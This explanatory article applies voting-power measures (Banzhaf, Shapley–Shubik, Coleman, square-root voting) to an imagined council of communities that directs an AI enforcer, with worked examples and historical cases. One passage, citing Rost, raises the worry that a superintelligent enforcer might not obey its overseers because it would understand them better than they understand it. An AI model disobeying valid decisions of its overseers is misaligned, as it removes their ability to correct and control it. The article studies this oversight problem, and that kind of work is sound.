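# Voting power in weighted councils of communities: who could command or block an AI enforcer

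## How can a council of communities direct an AI, and what is a winning coalition?

In weighted voting, members hold different numbers of votes, and a proposal passes if the votes in favour reach a set total. Shareholders vote this way, usually with one vote per share. *Representation-Compatible Power Indices* (2015) also counts parliaments as an example, provided that members of each party always vote together. A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. Someone who owns 49% of a company cannot change the result of a majority vote if one other person owns the remaining 51%. Mathematicians and political scientists have therefore devised several measures of voting power and applied them to bodies of states such as the EU Council and the International Monetary Fund.

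The same tools apply to a council of self-governing communities that directs an AI, though no such council exists yet. Suppose that many communities with different values live side by side. One AI system, the *enforcer*, applies the few rules that bind them all, such as a rule that no community may invade another. Each community has a delegate on a council that directs the enforcer. The council can pass an *instruction*, which tells the enforcer what to do under its existing rules, such as to inspect a suspected arms depot or reopen a road that one community has closed. It can also pass an *amendment*, which changes the enforcer's rules or the council's own voting rules.

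Whoever commands such a council also commands the enforcer. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes the risk that AI enforcement will give unprecedented legal power to the people who control the AI agents. A company might direct its agents to enforce some laws and ignore others as its business requires, and an authoritarian government might use them against dissenters. Giving control to a council appears to spread this power among its members, but how far it does so depends on the votes.

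### Where the idea comes from

Robert Nozick gave the setting its best-known form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick*, the book tries to justify a minimal state and to persuade readers that such a state could support many communities that together form a sort of utopia. Communities within this libertarian framework need not be libertarian themselves. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) gives the example of one community that keeps private property and another that runs as a commune or kibbutz. Nozick wanted a central authority to stop communities from seizing one another, to settle the conflicts they could not settle peacefully, and to protect each person's right to leave. He set aside how to control an authority strong enough to do all this, saying he had nothing special to add to the existing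 literature on federations and on checks and balances.

Forty years later the blogger Scott Alexander described a similar system in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), reposted by Slate Star Codex Abridged. He credits Nozick with a similar proposal. Groups of like-minded people settle an empty archipelago and found the societies they want. A united government, UniGov, runs a military whose only job at first is to crush any community that invades another. UniGov later also stops communities from polluting each other, keeps out broadcasts that a community does not want, and flies out anybody who asks to leave. A benevolent wizard works out these arrangements in the story, but actual communities would need some way to decide what their common enforcer should do, and a weighted vote is an obvious candidate.

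No such council exists, and few people have written about how one would work. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, claims that Nozick's vision has arguably come closer than any other to a consensus among effective altruists, rationalists and alignment researchers about good futures with advanced AI, but that hardly anyone has studied its mechanics. This is one writer's reading of a loose body of essays and would be hard to verify. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reports that no established literature deals directly with a limited governing role for a superintelligence. The closest practical proposals are for states to build AI together. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), from the research institute Forethought, sketches a US-led project in which other countries get a real say over a few decisions. Forethought describes most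 of the series as work in progress.

Any analysis of votes on the council also assumes that the enforcer obeys valid decisions. Rost gives reasons to doubt this for very capable systems. Legislatures can safely delegate power to central banks and regulators because they can monitor them and take the power back, whereas a superintelligent agent would understand its overseers far better than they understood it. Rost therefore asks that identifiable human institutions hold the power to override such an agent, and that using this power not require abilities they lack. A council might meet the first demand but not the second. We can work out who is entitled to give the enforcer an order by counting votes, but whether it would carry out the order is a technical problem that no voting rule can solve.

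### Weights, thresholds and coalitions

A vote in the council runs as follows. Somebody puts forward a proposal, each member answers yes or no, and the council adds up the votes of the members who answered yes. If the sum reaches the required total, the proposal passes. If it falls short, the enforcer carries on as before. Turna and Wormleighton (2026), in *A toric approach to social choice theory*, call arrangements of this kind status quo systems, since a "no" leaves things as they are. (The simple model has no abstentions.)

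A member's *weight* is the number of votes it holds. The *decision threshold*, often called the quota in the literature, is the number of votes a proposal needs to pass. The usual notation lists the threshold first and then the weights, so [51; 49, 49, 2] describes a council whose three members have 49, 49 and 2 votes and whose threshold is 51.

A *coalition* is any set of members, whether or not they have agreed on anything beforehand. It is a *winning coalition* if its combined weight reaches the threshold, and a *minimal winning coalition* if the departure of any one member would also make it lose. In [51; 49, 49, 2], no member can win alone. The two large members together have 98 votes, and either of them has exactly 51 with the small one. Any two members can therefore win, so the member with 2% of the votes has as much voting power as a member with 49%.

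Mason and Parsley (2011), in *A geometric and combinatorial view of weighted voting*, use the same example, written in fractions, to show how misleading weights can be. Three members with a third of the votes each would produce the same winning coalitions. Weights are only a way to represent the winning coalitions, which determine everything about a weighted vote.

Weighted voting does not always benefit small members. In the example [51; 47, 46, 5, 2] from *Representation-Compatible Power Indices*, any two of the first three members can win, so the member with 5 votes has as much power as the member with 47. The member with 2 votes is a *dummy*, meaning that its vote never changes the outcome. A member with 2 votes out of 100 can therefore have as much power as every other member in one council and none in another, depending on how the other members' votes add up.

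Small changes in the threshold can have the same effect. If the threshold in the council of three rises by one vote, to [52; 49, 49, 2], a large member can no longer win with the small one, because together they have only 51 votes. A proposal now passes only if both large members support it. The small member has become a dummy, and each large member has become a *veto player*, a member who belongs to every winning coalition.

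Members who cannot block a proposal alone may also be able to block it together. A *blocking coalition* is a set of members without whom no proposal can pass, so a veto player is a blocking coalition with one member. A coalition is blocking if the votes of all the other members add up to less than the threshold.

Vetoes written into a charter can often be expressed as voting weights. In the UN Security Council, a substantive resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, and each of the five permanent members can veto it. Leaving out abstentions, Turna and Wormleighton rewrite this rule as a weighted vote in which each permanent member has 7 votes, each of the ten other members has 1, and a resolution needs 39 to pass. All five permanent members plus any four others have exactly 39. If one permanent member votes against, the other fourteen members have only 38 votes between them. Some voting rules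 can't be expressed as weights, such as the United States' procedure for passing federal laws, which involves two chambers and a president.

A *dictator* is a member whose own votes reach the threshold, as the first member's do in [51; 60, 30, 10]. When the threshold exceeds half the votes, a council can have only one dictator, and if it has one, all the other members are dummies. *Enumeration of weighted games with minimum and an analysis of voting power* (2013) describes the dictator as the most extreme form of veto. This is accurate but may obscure the fact that a dictator can give the enforcer new orders as well as block them, while an ordinary veto player can only block them.

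### A council of five communities

An invented council of five communities illustrates these ideas. Communities A, B, C, D and E have 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 votes. The votes add up to 100 and match each community's percentage of the total population, so the council looks perfectly proportional. An instruction needs more than half the votes, or at least 51, and an amendment needs two-thirds, or at least 67. In the notation, the rule for instructions is [51; 40, 25, 20, 10, 5]. The figures given for this council are calculated directly from these votes.

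Five members can form 32 coalitions, including the empty one. To find the minimal winning coalitions, it is easier to start with the largest member and work out how many more votes it needs than to check all 32.

A has 40 votes and needs at least 11 more to win. Either B or C can supply them, so A and B win together (written AB), as do A and C (AC). D has only 10 votes and E only 5, so neither is enough alone, but together they add 15, so ADE wins. Every other winning coalition that includes A contains AB, AC or ADE.

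Without A, the other four communities have 60 votes and can spare at most 9. They can lose E, which has 5, but not D, which has 10, or B or C, which each have more. BCD is therefore the only minimal winning coalition that excludes A.

| Minimal winning coalition for instructions | Votes | Votes left if its smallest member drops out |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 65 | 40 |
| AC | 60 | 40 |
| ADE | 55 | 50 |
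| BCD | 55 | 45 |

The last column shows that the four coalitions are minimal. Removing the smallest member reduces a coalition's weight the least, so if that is enough to defeat it, removing any other member would be too. The list is also complete, because 15 of the 32 possible coalitions win and each of those 15 contains at least one of the four.

The coalition of A and D holds exactly 50 votes, and so do its opponents B, C and E. If the council required only half the votes for an instruction instead of more than half, both sides could win. A and D could order the enforcer to open a border while B, C and E ordered it to keep the same border shut, and both orders would be valid. Mason and Parsley call a voting rule *proper* when a coalition and its opponents can never both win. This seems close to a minimum requirement for a council in charge of an enforcer. A threshold above half guarantees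 it, but can cause an occasional deadlock in which neither side can instruct the enforcer.

The table also shows that B has no more power over instructions than C, although it has a quarter more people and a quarter more votes. Swapping B and C throughout the list turns AB into AC and AC into AB and leaves the other two coalitions unchanged, so the list stays the same. The weights [8; 5, 3, 3, 2, 1], which give B and C equal votes, would produce exactly the same winning coalitions. *Enumeration of weighted games with minimum and an analysis of voting power* notes that a weighted voting rule can always be written with other weights. A dispute over whether B deserves 25 votes or 24 may therefore be only about prestige.

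### What it means to control the council

Controlling a council like this one can mean different things. One is being able to pass a proposal alone. No community can do this, since A, the largest, is 11 votes short of passing even an instruction.

They may be more worried about obstruction. No single community can block an instruction. B, C and D can outvote A, and if any other community refuses its support, A can pass the instruction with either B or C. But A can block any amendment, because amendments need 67 votes and the four smaller communities have only 60 in total. This veto does not let A rewrite the enforcer's rules, but a failed vote leaves the old rules in force. If those rules already suit A, the veto may give it all the control it wants.

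The list of winning coalitions only partly shows whose vote is likely to make the difference. E, with its 5 votes, can neither pass nor stop an instruction alone, but it is not a dummy, since A and D need it to win. E's vote decides the outcome only when A and D are in favour and B and C are against. Researchers call a case like this, in which one member's vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one, a *swing*.

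How much power E's single swing gives it depends on how often that situation arises. If A and D share a river and regularly quarrel with B and C over the water, E may often cast the deciding vote, but it never will if A and B always vote alike. The weights and the threshold are the same in both cases, so measuring E's power also requires an assumption about how the other communities are likely to vote.

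## How do the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices measure voting power?

The simplest assumption is that we know nothing about how the other members will vote. We then treat each of their votes as a fair coin toss, so every combination of yes and no votes is equally likely, and a member's power is its chance of having a swing. Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, built the first proper measure of voting power on this assumption in 1946, with the new United Nations in mind. *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) describes how researchers then forgot his work for half a century while others reinvented it.

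Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the Constitutional Convention of 1787, made a rough attempt to measure voting power long before either index existed. He saw that votes and power are different things, and he feared that the large states would dominate the House of Representatives if each state's members always voted together. Felsenthal and Machover checked his case and found his fear unfounded, because each state's power would have been almost exactly proportional to its votes.

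### Votes without swings in Nassau County

John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, reached Penrose's idea independently in 1965. The US Supreme Court had recently ruled that citizens' votes should count as equally as possible, and some legislatures hoped to comply by giving delegates from larger districts more votes. According to Macmillan's *Suggested Readings*, Banzhaf used his index in his article *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work* to show that the voting system of the Nassau County Board of Supervisors, in New York State, was unfair.

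According to the New York Supreme Court's *Franklin v. Mandeville* (1968), the board had six members, two from the town of Hempstead and one each from North Hempstead, Oyster Bay, Glen Cove and Long Beach. In 1964 the two Hempstead supervisors had 31 votes each, Oyster Bay had 28, North Hempstead had 21, and Long Beach and Glen Cove had 2 each. A motion needed 58 of the 115 votes.

Any two of the three largest members could pass a motion, because even the weakest pair had 59 votes. If only one of the three was in favour, it could gather at most 56 votes, with every smaller member on its side. The two Hempstead supervisors and Oyster Bay therefore settled every vote between them. North Hempstead, Long Beach and Glen Cove had 25 votes, more than a fifth of the total, and never had a swing. North Hempstead's 21 votes were worth exactly as much as Glen Cove's 2. (New York's courts later accepted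 Banzhaf's measure, as Walther notes in *An Analysis of Weighted Voting Systems Using the Banzhaf Value*.)

### Counting swings

In a council of *n* members, the other *n* − 1 can divide into yes and no in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways. Suppose that member *i* has a swing in ηᵢ of them. Then:

absolute Banzhaf measure of *i* = ηᵢ / 2ⁿ⁻¹

Banzhaf index of *i* = ηᵢ / (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ)

The absolute Banzhaf measure is a probability, while the Banzhaf index is a member's share of all the members' swings, so the indices add up to 100%. Felsenthal and Machover point out that Banzhaf proposed only the count of swings, which his followers turned into shares.

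In the council of five communities, A, B, C, D and E have 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 votes, and an instruction needs 51 votes to pass. A has a swing when the other communities in favour have between 11 and 50 votes in total, because the instruction then passes only with A's support. Of the 16 possible coalitions of the other four, three have fewer than 11 votes (the empty one, D alone and E alone) and two have more than 50 (BCD and BCDE), which leaves A with 11 swings.

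The same method gives the other communities' swings. B has a swing when the communities voting with it have between 26 and 50 votes, as A, AD, AE, CD and CDE do. C also has five swings, with A, AD, AE, BD and BDE. D has three, with AE, BC and BCE, and E has one, with AD. The five communities have 25 swings in all, so A's Banzhaf index is 11/25, or 44%.

A member with *w* votes decides the outcome when the combined votes of the other members in a coalition fall within a range exactly *w* votes wide. More votes widen the range, but power depends on how many coalitions fall inside it. This is why B has no more power than C despite having five more votes.

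Penrose measured power by how far a member's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half, because a member with no influence is still on the winning side half the time by luck. A is on the winning side in 27 of the 32 possible votes on an instruction, or 84.4%. The excess of 34.4 percentage points is half of A's absolute Banzhaf measure, which is 11/16 or 68.8%. The excess is always half of that measure, because a member is on the winning side every time it has a swing and half the time when it doesn't. Penrose doubled his measure in 1952, which made it identical to the absolute Banzhaf measure.

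### Counting orderings

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik's *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954) applied game theory to legislatures, partly because a voting system's structure can hide a bias its designers never intended. Their index is instead based on members declaring their support for a proposal one after another, in random order. The member whose votes first bring the total to the threshold or above it is the *pivot*. If the order is E, C, A, B, D, the running total goes from 5 to 25 to 65 to 90. A is the pivot for an instruction, which needs 51 votes, and B is the pivot for an amendment, which needs 67.

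A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orderings in which it is the pivot. There is no need to write the orderings out, because each swing corresponds to a known number of them. If *i* has a swing with a coalition of *s* other members, those *s* members can come before it in *s*! orders and the remaining members can follow in (*n* − *s* − 1)! orders. (The exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers up to that one, so 4! is 24, and 0! counts as 1.) The formula is therefore:

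Shapley–Shubik index of *i* = the sum, over all of *i*'s swings, of *s*! × (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!

Five members have 5! = 120 orderings. A swing with one other member accounts for 6 of them, with two others for 4, with three others for 6, and with all four others for 24. For instructions, A has two swings with one other community (B or C), six with two others and three with three others. These account for 2 × 6 + 6 × 4 + 3 × 6 = 54 of the 120 orderings, or 45%.

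The table gives the results of a full count for both kinds of decision.

| Community | Votes | Swings, instructions | Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index | Swings, amendments | Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 11 | 44% | 45% | 9 | 42.9% | 53.3% |
| B | 25 | 5 | 20% | 20% | 5 | 23.8% | 20% |
| C | 20 | 5 | 20% | 20% | 3 | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| D | 10 | 3 | 12% | 11.7% | 3 | 14.3% | 11.7% |
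| E | 5 | 1 | 4% | 3.3% | 1 | 4.8% | 3.3% |

The two indices give nearly the same values for instructions, and both are fairly close to the communities' shares of the votes. For amendments, their values for A differ by more than ten points.

The two indices can also differ widely for real councils. Shapley and Shubik's best-known result concerned the UN Security Council, which in 1954 had eleven members and needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members. A non-permanent member is the pivot only if it comes seventh, after all five permanent members and exactly one other. This happens in one ordering out of 462, so the six non-permanent members together had 1.3% of the power and the permanent members had 98.7%. Counting swings, as the Banzhaf index does, gives the permanent members 90.5% and the others 9.5%, about seven times their Shapley–Shubik share.

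### Why A's two indices move in opposite directions

When the threshold rises from 51 to 67, A loses four swings because it can no longer win with B alone, with C alone, with C and E, or with D and E. It gains two because B, C and D can no longer win without it, even if E joins them. A's swings therefore fall from 11 to 9, while the other communities' combined swings fall from 14 to 12. A's drop is proportionally larger, so its Banzhaf index falls from 44% to 42.9%.

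A gains more orderings than it loses. The four lost swings accounted for 6 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 20 orderings, and the two new ones account for 6 + 24 = 30. A is now the pivot in 64 orderings instead of 54, so its Shapley–Shubik index rises from 45% to 53.3%.

Most of that gain comes from one situation, in which the other four communities support an amendment and only A has yet to agree. In the Banzhaf count this is one case out of 16. In the Shapley–Shubik count it has a weight of one in five, because A comes last in a fifth of all orderings. Leech (2002), in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*, notes that the Shapley–Shubik formula always favours swings with very few or very many other members, and finds no intuitive reason why the size of a coalition should matter. One possible reason is that communities do not vote at random. If most amendments are uncontroversial,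 the other four may all agree much more often than one time in 16, and A's veto would then matter more often than the Banzhaf count implies.

B's Banzhaf index rises from 20% to 23.8% for amendments, but B has five swings under either threshold, so its chance of deciding the outcome stays at 5/16. Its share grew only because other communities lost swings. Felsenthal and Machover call it an error to infer greater power from a rising Banzhaf index, and they admit to having made it themselves. The index can compare members under one rule, but comparing one member's power under two rules requires the absolute measure.

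### Coleman's three measures

Neither index shows that A has a veto over amendments, and A's absolute Banzhaf measure falls from 11/16 to 9/16 when it gains one. The sociologist James Coleman devised separate measures for the power to stop a decision and the power to bring one about. He first set them out in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and published them more widely in 1971. Like Banzhaf, he counted each coalition once, whatever order its members voted in.

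Every swing joins two coalitions, a winning one that includes the member and a losing one that doesn't. Coleman divided the number of swings by each kind in turn:

power to prevent action = the member's swings / all winning coalitions

power to initiate action = the member's swings / all losing coalitions

Fifteen of the 32 coalitions can pass an instruction, and A could defeat 11 of them by withdrawing, so its power to prevent is 11/15. It could turn 11 of the 17 losing coalitions into winning ones by joining, so its power to initiate is 11/17. Only nine coalitions can pass an amendment. A is a veto player and belongs to all nine, so its power to prevent rises to 9/9, or 1, while its power to initiate falls to 9/23.

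| Community | Prevent an instruction | Initiate an instruction | Prevent an amendment | Initiate an amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 65% | 100% | 39% |
| B | 33% | 29% | 56% | 22% |
| C | 33% | 29% | 33% | 13% |
| D | 20% | 18% | 33% | 13% |
| E | 7% | 6% | 11% | 4% |

Every community has less power to initiate an amendment than an instruction, and at least as much power to prevent one. A's absolute Banzhaf measure obscures this change because it is the harmonic mean of the two powers, so the large rise in A's power to prevent partly cancels the large fall in its power to initiate.

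Coleman's third measure, the *power to act*, applies to the whole council. It is the share of all possible coalitions that are winning. In the council of five, it is 15/32 (47%) for instructions and 9/32 (28%) for amendments.

Coleman concluded that the Security Council's rules had nearly immobilised it from the start, and that its later enlargement weakened it further. A count of the coalitions supports this. In the original council, 57 of the 2,048 possible coalitions could pass a resolution, or 2.8%. In the present council of fifteen, where nine votes are needed, 848 of 32,768 can, or 2.6%. These percentages would poorly predict how many resolutions pass, because diplomats don't vote at random and seldom propose a resolution they expect to lose. Coleman himself said that an analysis of the rules could inform predictions of behaviour but was not a sufficient basis for them.

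A low power to act protects existing rules. Coleman linked it to the difficulty of restraining public nuisances such as water pollution.

### Influence or a share of a prize

The two indices rest on different ideas of power, which Felsenthal and Machover call *I-power* (for influence) and *P-power* (for prize). I-power is a member's ability to affect whether a proposal passes. P-power is the share a member can expect of a fixed prize that goes to the winners. Penrose, Banzhaf and Coleman were measuring influence. Shapley and Shubik adapted a formula that Shapley devised in 1953 for games in which players form coalitions and share the gains, so their index measures a share of a prize.

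Coleman objected in 1971 that the usual problem in a collective body is to control what the body does, and that its actions have consequences the winners cannot divide up as they please. A decision to reopen a road, for example, affects every community that uses the road, including those that voted against it. Parties that form a government and divide the ministries among themselves are in a different position, because they are competing for something like a prize.

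Power as a share of a prize has a fixed total, so one member's gain must be another's loss, whereas power as influence can rise or fall for all members at once. Consider five members with one vote each. If three votes are enough, a member has a swing when exactly two of the other four are in favour, which happens in 6 of 16 cases. If all five must agree, it has a swing in only 1 of 16. Everyone has much less influence under unanimity, but the Shapley–Shubik index is 20% for each member under both rules, because five identical members must split a prize equally.

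Some criticism of the Banzhaf index confuses the two ideas. In 1980 the political theorist Brian Barry dismissed the index as a gimmick, partly because it counts some coalitions more often than others. In the council of five, BCD adds three swings to the count because any of its three members could defeat an instruction by leaving, while AB adds two. B, C and D could each change the outcome, and one member's chance of doing so doesn't reduce another's. The difference would be strange if the members were dividing a prize, because BCD would have more of it to divide than AB. Felsenthal and Machover conclude that Barry judged a measure of influence as if it were a measure of shares.

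Shapley and Shubik claimed that any other way of assigning power would lead to logical inconsistency. They argued that only their index both treats members in equal positions equally and gives consistent results when two independent committees are considered together. Felsenthal and Machover reply that the proof covers a much wider class of games than yes-or-no votes and fails when restricted to those votes. Pradeep Dubey repaired the proof in 1975 by adding a condition, but Felsenthal and Machover see no compelling reason to accept it, so the mathematics does not settle which index to use.

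### One large member among many small ones

The choice between the two indices matters most when a council has one large member and many small ones. Petróczy (2026), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, gives one member 20% of the votes, divides the remaining 80% equally among a growing number of small members, and sets the threshold at half.

| Number of small members | Large member's Banzhaf index | Large member's Shapley–Shubik index |
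|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47.7% | 25.5% |
| 100 | 74.4% | 24.8% |
| 200 | 97.7% | 24.9% |
| 300 | 99.9% | 24.9% |

In a council with one large member and 300 small ones, the large member has nearly all the power by the Banzhaf index but a quarter of it by the Shapley–Shubik index, although the votes and the threshold are the same.

The large member decides the outcome when the small members in favour hold between 30% and 50% of all votes. If 300 small members each vote by coin toss, about half vote yes. Their votes in favour then come to about 40% of the total and rarely differ from that by more than a few points, so the large member is decisive almost every time. A small member would be decisive only if the others were almost exactly one vote short, which hardly ever happens.

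In a random ordering, by contrast, the large member is equally likely to be in any position. The small members ahead of it may hold anywhere from 0% to 80% of the votes, and it is the pivot if they hold between 30% and 50%. That range covers 20 of the 80 points, so the large member is the pivot in a quarter of orderings.

Philip Straffin showed in 1977 that the Shapley–Shubik index can also be read as a measure of influence, if we change the assumption about how members vote. Suppose all members are equally likely to support a given proposal, but this likelihood varies between proposals, anywhere from 0 to 100%. Some proposals are then popular with nearly everyone and others with nearly no one, and the large member decides only those on which the small members are fairly evenly split. Felsenthal and Machover object that this treats the voters as clones, and that the result no longer depends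 on the rules alone. Still, Straffin's reading makes the choice between the indices a factual question about how members vote. A member with 20% of the votes is close to a dictator if the small members judge each proposal independently, but has much less say if their support rises and falls together.

### Which index suits control of an enforcer?

Most of the council's decisions, such as an instruction to inspect an arms depot or an amendment about pollution, apply to every community. The relevant kind of power is therefore influence, meaning how likely a community's vote is to change the outcome. This favours the absolute Banzhaf measure, together with Coleman's power to prevent and power to initiate, which measure the power to block and the power to command separately.

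Leech provided some evidence for this choice by comparing both indices across 444 large British companies, using shareholdings from 1985 and 1986. Studies of American companies going back to the 1930s had suggested that a holding of about 20% is often enough for working control if the other shares are widely scattered, and the London Stock Exchange defined a controlling holding as 30%. A good index should therefore be close to 100% for most shareholders with holdings this large, but not where a second shareholder has about as much.

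The largest shareholder had a similar share of the votes in two of the companies, 22.2% in the insurer Sun Life and 22.6% in Liberty. The second largest had 3.5% in Sun Life and 22.6% in Liberty. The largest shareholder's Banzhaf index was at least 98% in Sun Life and about 20% in Liberty, when Leech assumed that the remaining shares were in as few hands as possible. The Shapley–Shubik index was 28% in Sun Life and 25% in Liberty, so it differed little even though only Liberty had two equally large shareholders. Leech concluded that the Shapley–Shubik index is unsuitable for measuring shareholders' power, and Petróczy cites similar work by him as a reason to use only the Banzhaf index for the IMF.

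The test depends on expert opinion about who controls a company, because nobody can observe control directly. Leech also excludes votes on how to divide the profits, since his method would otherwise imply that a dominant shareholder could take everyone else's money. He assumes that high standards of corporate governance prevent this, but a council in command of an enforcer might not be bound by such standards. If a majority could amend the rules so that the enforcer collected tolls from the losing communities and paid them to the winners, the council would be dividing spoils. The Shapley–Shubik index would then measure something real, though imperfectly, since the spoils would be unlikely to be the same size every time. An unamendable rule against such transfers would strengthen the case for the Banzhaf measure.

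Some researchers report both indices. Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor (2025), in *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*, do so because each index has its own justification. They found a rare case in which the two rank members differently, so the choice of index can affect who comes out ahead as well as by how much. In the council of five, the two indices never rank two communities in opposite orders, although they differ on the size of A's lead for amendments. Reporting both takes little extra work, and a wide gap between them is a sign that the answer depends on how the members vote.

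### Computing power in large councils

We can check 32 coalitions by hand, but each new member doubles the number. A council of 30 has about a billion, and the IMF's Board of Governors, with 191 members, has about 3 × 10⁵⁷, which is too many for any computer to check one by one.

A program can avoid listing every coalition by counting how many coalitions reach each vote total. This works because whether A has a swing depends only on how many votes the other supporters have, and B and E together have 30 votes, just as C and D do. The program adds the members one at a time. With only E, the possible totals are 0 and 5. Adding D gives 0, 5, 10 and 15, and adding C and B extends the list to 16 totals between 0 and 60, counting repeats. A has a swing for each of the eleven totals between 11 and 50. The number of distinct totals can never exceed the number of votes, however many coalitions there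 are. For the Shapley–Shubik index, the program must also record how many members each coalition has, which takes more work.

Petróczy uses a refinement of this idea, a *binary decision diagram*. It branches on each member's yes or no and merges branches from which the same later votes lead to the same results. With *n* members, checking every coalition takes a number of steps proportional to *n* × 2ⁿ. The diagram needs at most about *n* × *q* × log *q*, where *q* is the threshold in votes. Kovács and colleagues use the same software for the EU Council, whose rule requires both enough states and enough population.

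When the number of voters is very large or unknown, researchers use approximations. Leech had data only on shareholdings above 0.25%, so he also treated the rest as an "ocean" of infinitely many tiny holders. Dubey and Shapley's *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (1979) studied how the Banzhaf index behaves as small voters multiply, and Leech uses a shortcut from their work. Half the ocean can be expected to vote yes, so one can subtract half its votes from the threshold and calculate the index for the large members alone. In Petróczy's example, the ocean has 80% of the votes, which lowers the threshold from 50% to 10%. The member with 20% can exceed that threshold alone, so its Banzhaf index approaches 100%.

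Exact methods are now fast enough to compare many rules before anyone adopts one. Petróczy calculated the power of all 191 IMF members at every threshold from 50% to 87%, and a council of communities could do the same whenever a census changed its weights.

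## When should votes follow the square root of population?

The measures so far treat delegates as voters with their own opinions. If delegates speak for their citizens, we can also ask whether a citizen of A has as much influence over the enforcer as a citizen of E. Suppose the council uses a *two-tier vote*, in which citizens vote on each proposal within their own community and their delegate then casts all the community's votes for the winning side. The US Electoral College works similarly, because almost every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins there.

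Penrose argued in 1946 that a delegate's power should grow only with the square root of the population the delegate represents, so a community with 100 times as many people as another should have ten times as much power. In his view, votes in proportion to population, as in the council of five, give the citizens of large communities too much influence, even though they seem to treat citizens equally.

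### A citizen's chance of deciding the vote at home

Penrose's argument starts inside a single community. Suppose it has *n* voters, where *n* is odd, and each votes yes or no independently, as if by coin toss. One citizen's vote decides the result only if the others split evenly. If we write *n* as 2*j* + 1, there are 2*j* others, and the probability that exactly *j* of them vote yes is:

(2*j*)! / (*j*! × *j*! × 2²ʲ)

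With five voters this is 6/16, or 37.5%. For large communities, Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2011), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, simplify the factorials with Stirling's approximation, which replaces *k*! with √(2π*k*) × (*k*/e)ᵏ. Most of the terms cancel, leaving 1/√(π*j*). Since *j* is about half of *n*:

chance of deciding the vote at home ≈ √(2 / (π*n*))

The approximation gives 35.7% for five voters, which is already close. The chance is about 1 in 125 in a community of 10,000 and about 1 in 1,250 in a community of a million. A community 100 times larger therefore gives each citizen a tenth of the chance, not a hundredth.

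The chance falls this slowly because heads and tails mostly cancel out. The number of yes votes will usually be within 100 of 5,000 among 10,000 voters, and within 1,000 of 500,000 among a million. With a hundred times as many voters, the range of likely results is only ten times wider, so an exact tie is ten times rarer.

### Why delegates need square-root power

A citizen decides the council's vote if her own vote is decisive at home and her delegate has a swing in the council. When everyone votes independently, we can multiply the two probabilities:

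citizen's influence = √(2 / (π*n*)) × delegate's absolute Banzhaf measure

The first factor shrinks with the square root of the population, so citizens of different communities have equal influence only if the second factor, the delegate's power, grows at the same rate. Votes proportional to the square root of population are therefore fair only if they give delegates power in the same proportion.

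In the council of five, A has four times D's population, so a citizen of A is half as likely as a citizen of D to decide the vote at home. To make up for this, A's delegate should have twice as much power as D's. When votes are proportional to population, however, A's delegate has 11 swings on instructions and D's has three, so a citizen of A has 1.8 times as much influence as a citizen of D, and 3.9 times as much as a citizen of E.

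Życzkowski and Słomczyński give a more extreme example, a union of one country with 80 million people and eight countries with 10 million each. If votes are proportional to population and a proposal needs more than half of them, the large country needs only one ally. It has a swing in 255 of the 256 possible coalitions of the other countries, while each small country has a swing in only one. The square root rule would make the large country only about 2.8 times (the square root of eight) as powerful as a small one.

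Another argument for the rule is that, if citizens vote independently, the expected net support behind a delegate's vote (supporters minus opponents) also grows with the square root of the population. If 5,040 citizens support a proposal and 4,960 oppose it, the delegate's yes reflects a net majority of 80. The expected margin in a community of *n* voters is about √(2*n*/π), which is 80 people in a community of 10,000 and 800 in a community of a million.

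Życzkowski and Słomczyński illustrate the danger of proportional votes with an invented union of 100 million people. A country of 49 million supports a proposal by 25 million to 24 million, and three countries of one million each support it by two to one. Three countries of 16 million each oppose it by three to one. With proportional votes the proposal passes by 52 to 48, although 61% of the people are against it. With square-root votes it gets only 10 of 22 and fails. They chose the numbers to make the point, but the advantage of square-root votes is not limited to this example. Combined with a simple majority, they minimise the average number of citizens who disagree with the council's decision, provided that citizens vote independently and every country is large.

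### The Jagiellonian compromise

Penrose's rule sets a target for the delegates' power but doesn't specify the votes and threshold that would meet it. In *Voting in the European Union* (2004), the mathematician Wojciech Słomczyński and the physicist Karol Życzkowski, of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, proposed a way to set both for the EU Council. Each country would have votes in proportion to the square root of its population, and the council would set the threshold so that each country's share of the power matched its share of the votes. The press named this the Jagiellonian compromise, and Poland campaigned for square-root voting in 2007.

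To find that threshold, Słomczyński and Życzkowski, in *Penrose voting system and optimal quota*, calculated each country's ratio of power to votes as the threshold rose. For the 25 countries then in the EU, the ratios were all nearly equal at a threshold of 62%. For 27 countries the best threshold was 61.4%, which would give Germany 9.55% of the votes and 9.54% of the power, and Malta 0.66% of both. Unions with random populations behaved similarly, with an average best threshold of 66% for ten members. Kirsch and Langner (2008), in *Invariably Suboptimal*, agree that the system satisfies the square-root law very accurately, though they describe the law as ideal only under certain assumptions. A few associations have used square-root votes, including the International Mycological Association and the World Federalist Movement.

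A formula gives the approximate threshold without any search. If *N* is a member's population and Σ means the sum over all members:

threshold = ½ × (1 + √Σ*N* / Σ√*N*)

If every delegate votes by coin toss, the votes in favour average half the total, and the formula adds exactly one standard deviation to that average. The number of votes in favour roughly follows a bell curve, which is almost straight one standard deviation from its centre. Doubling a member's votes doubles the width of the range in which it has a swing. Because the curve is almost straight there, this almost exactly doubles the member's probability of having a swing, so its power is nearly proportional to its votes.

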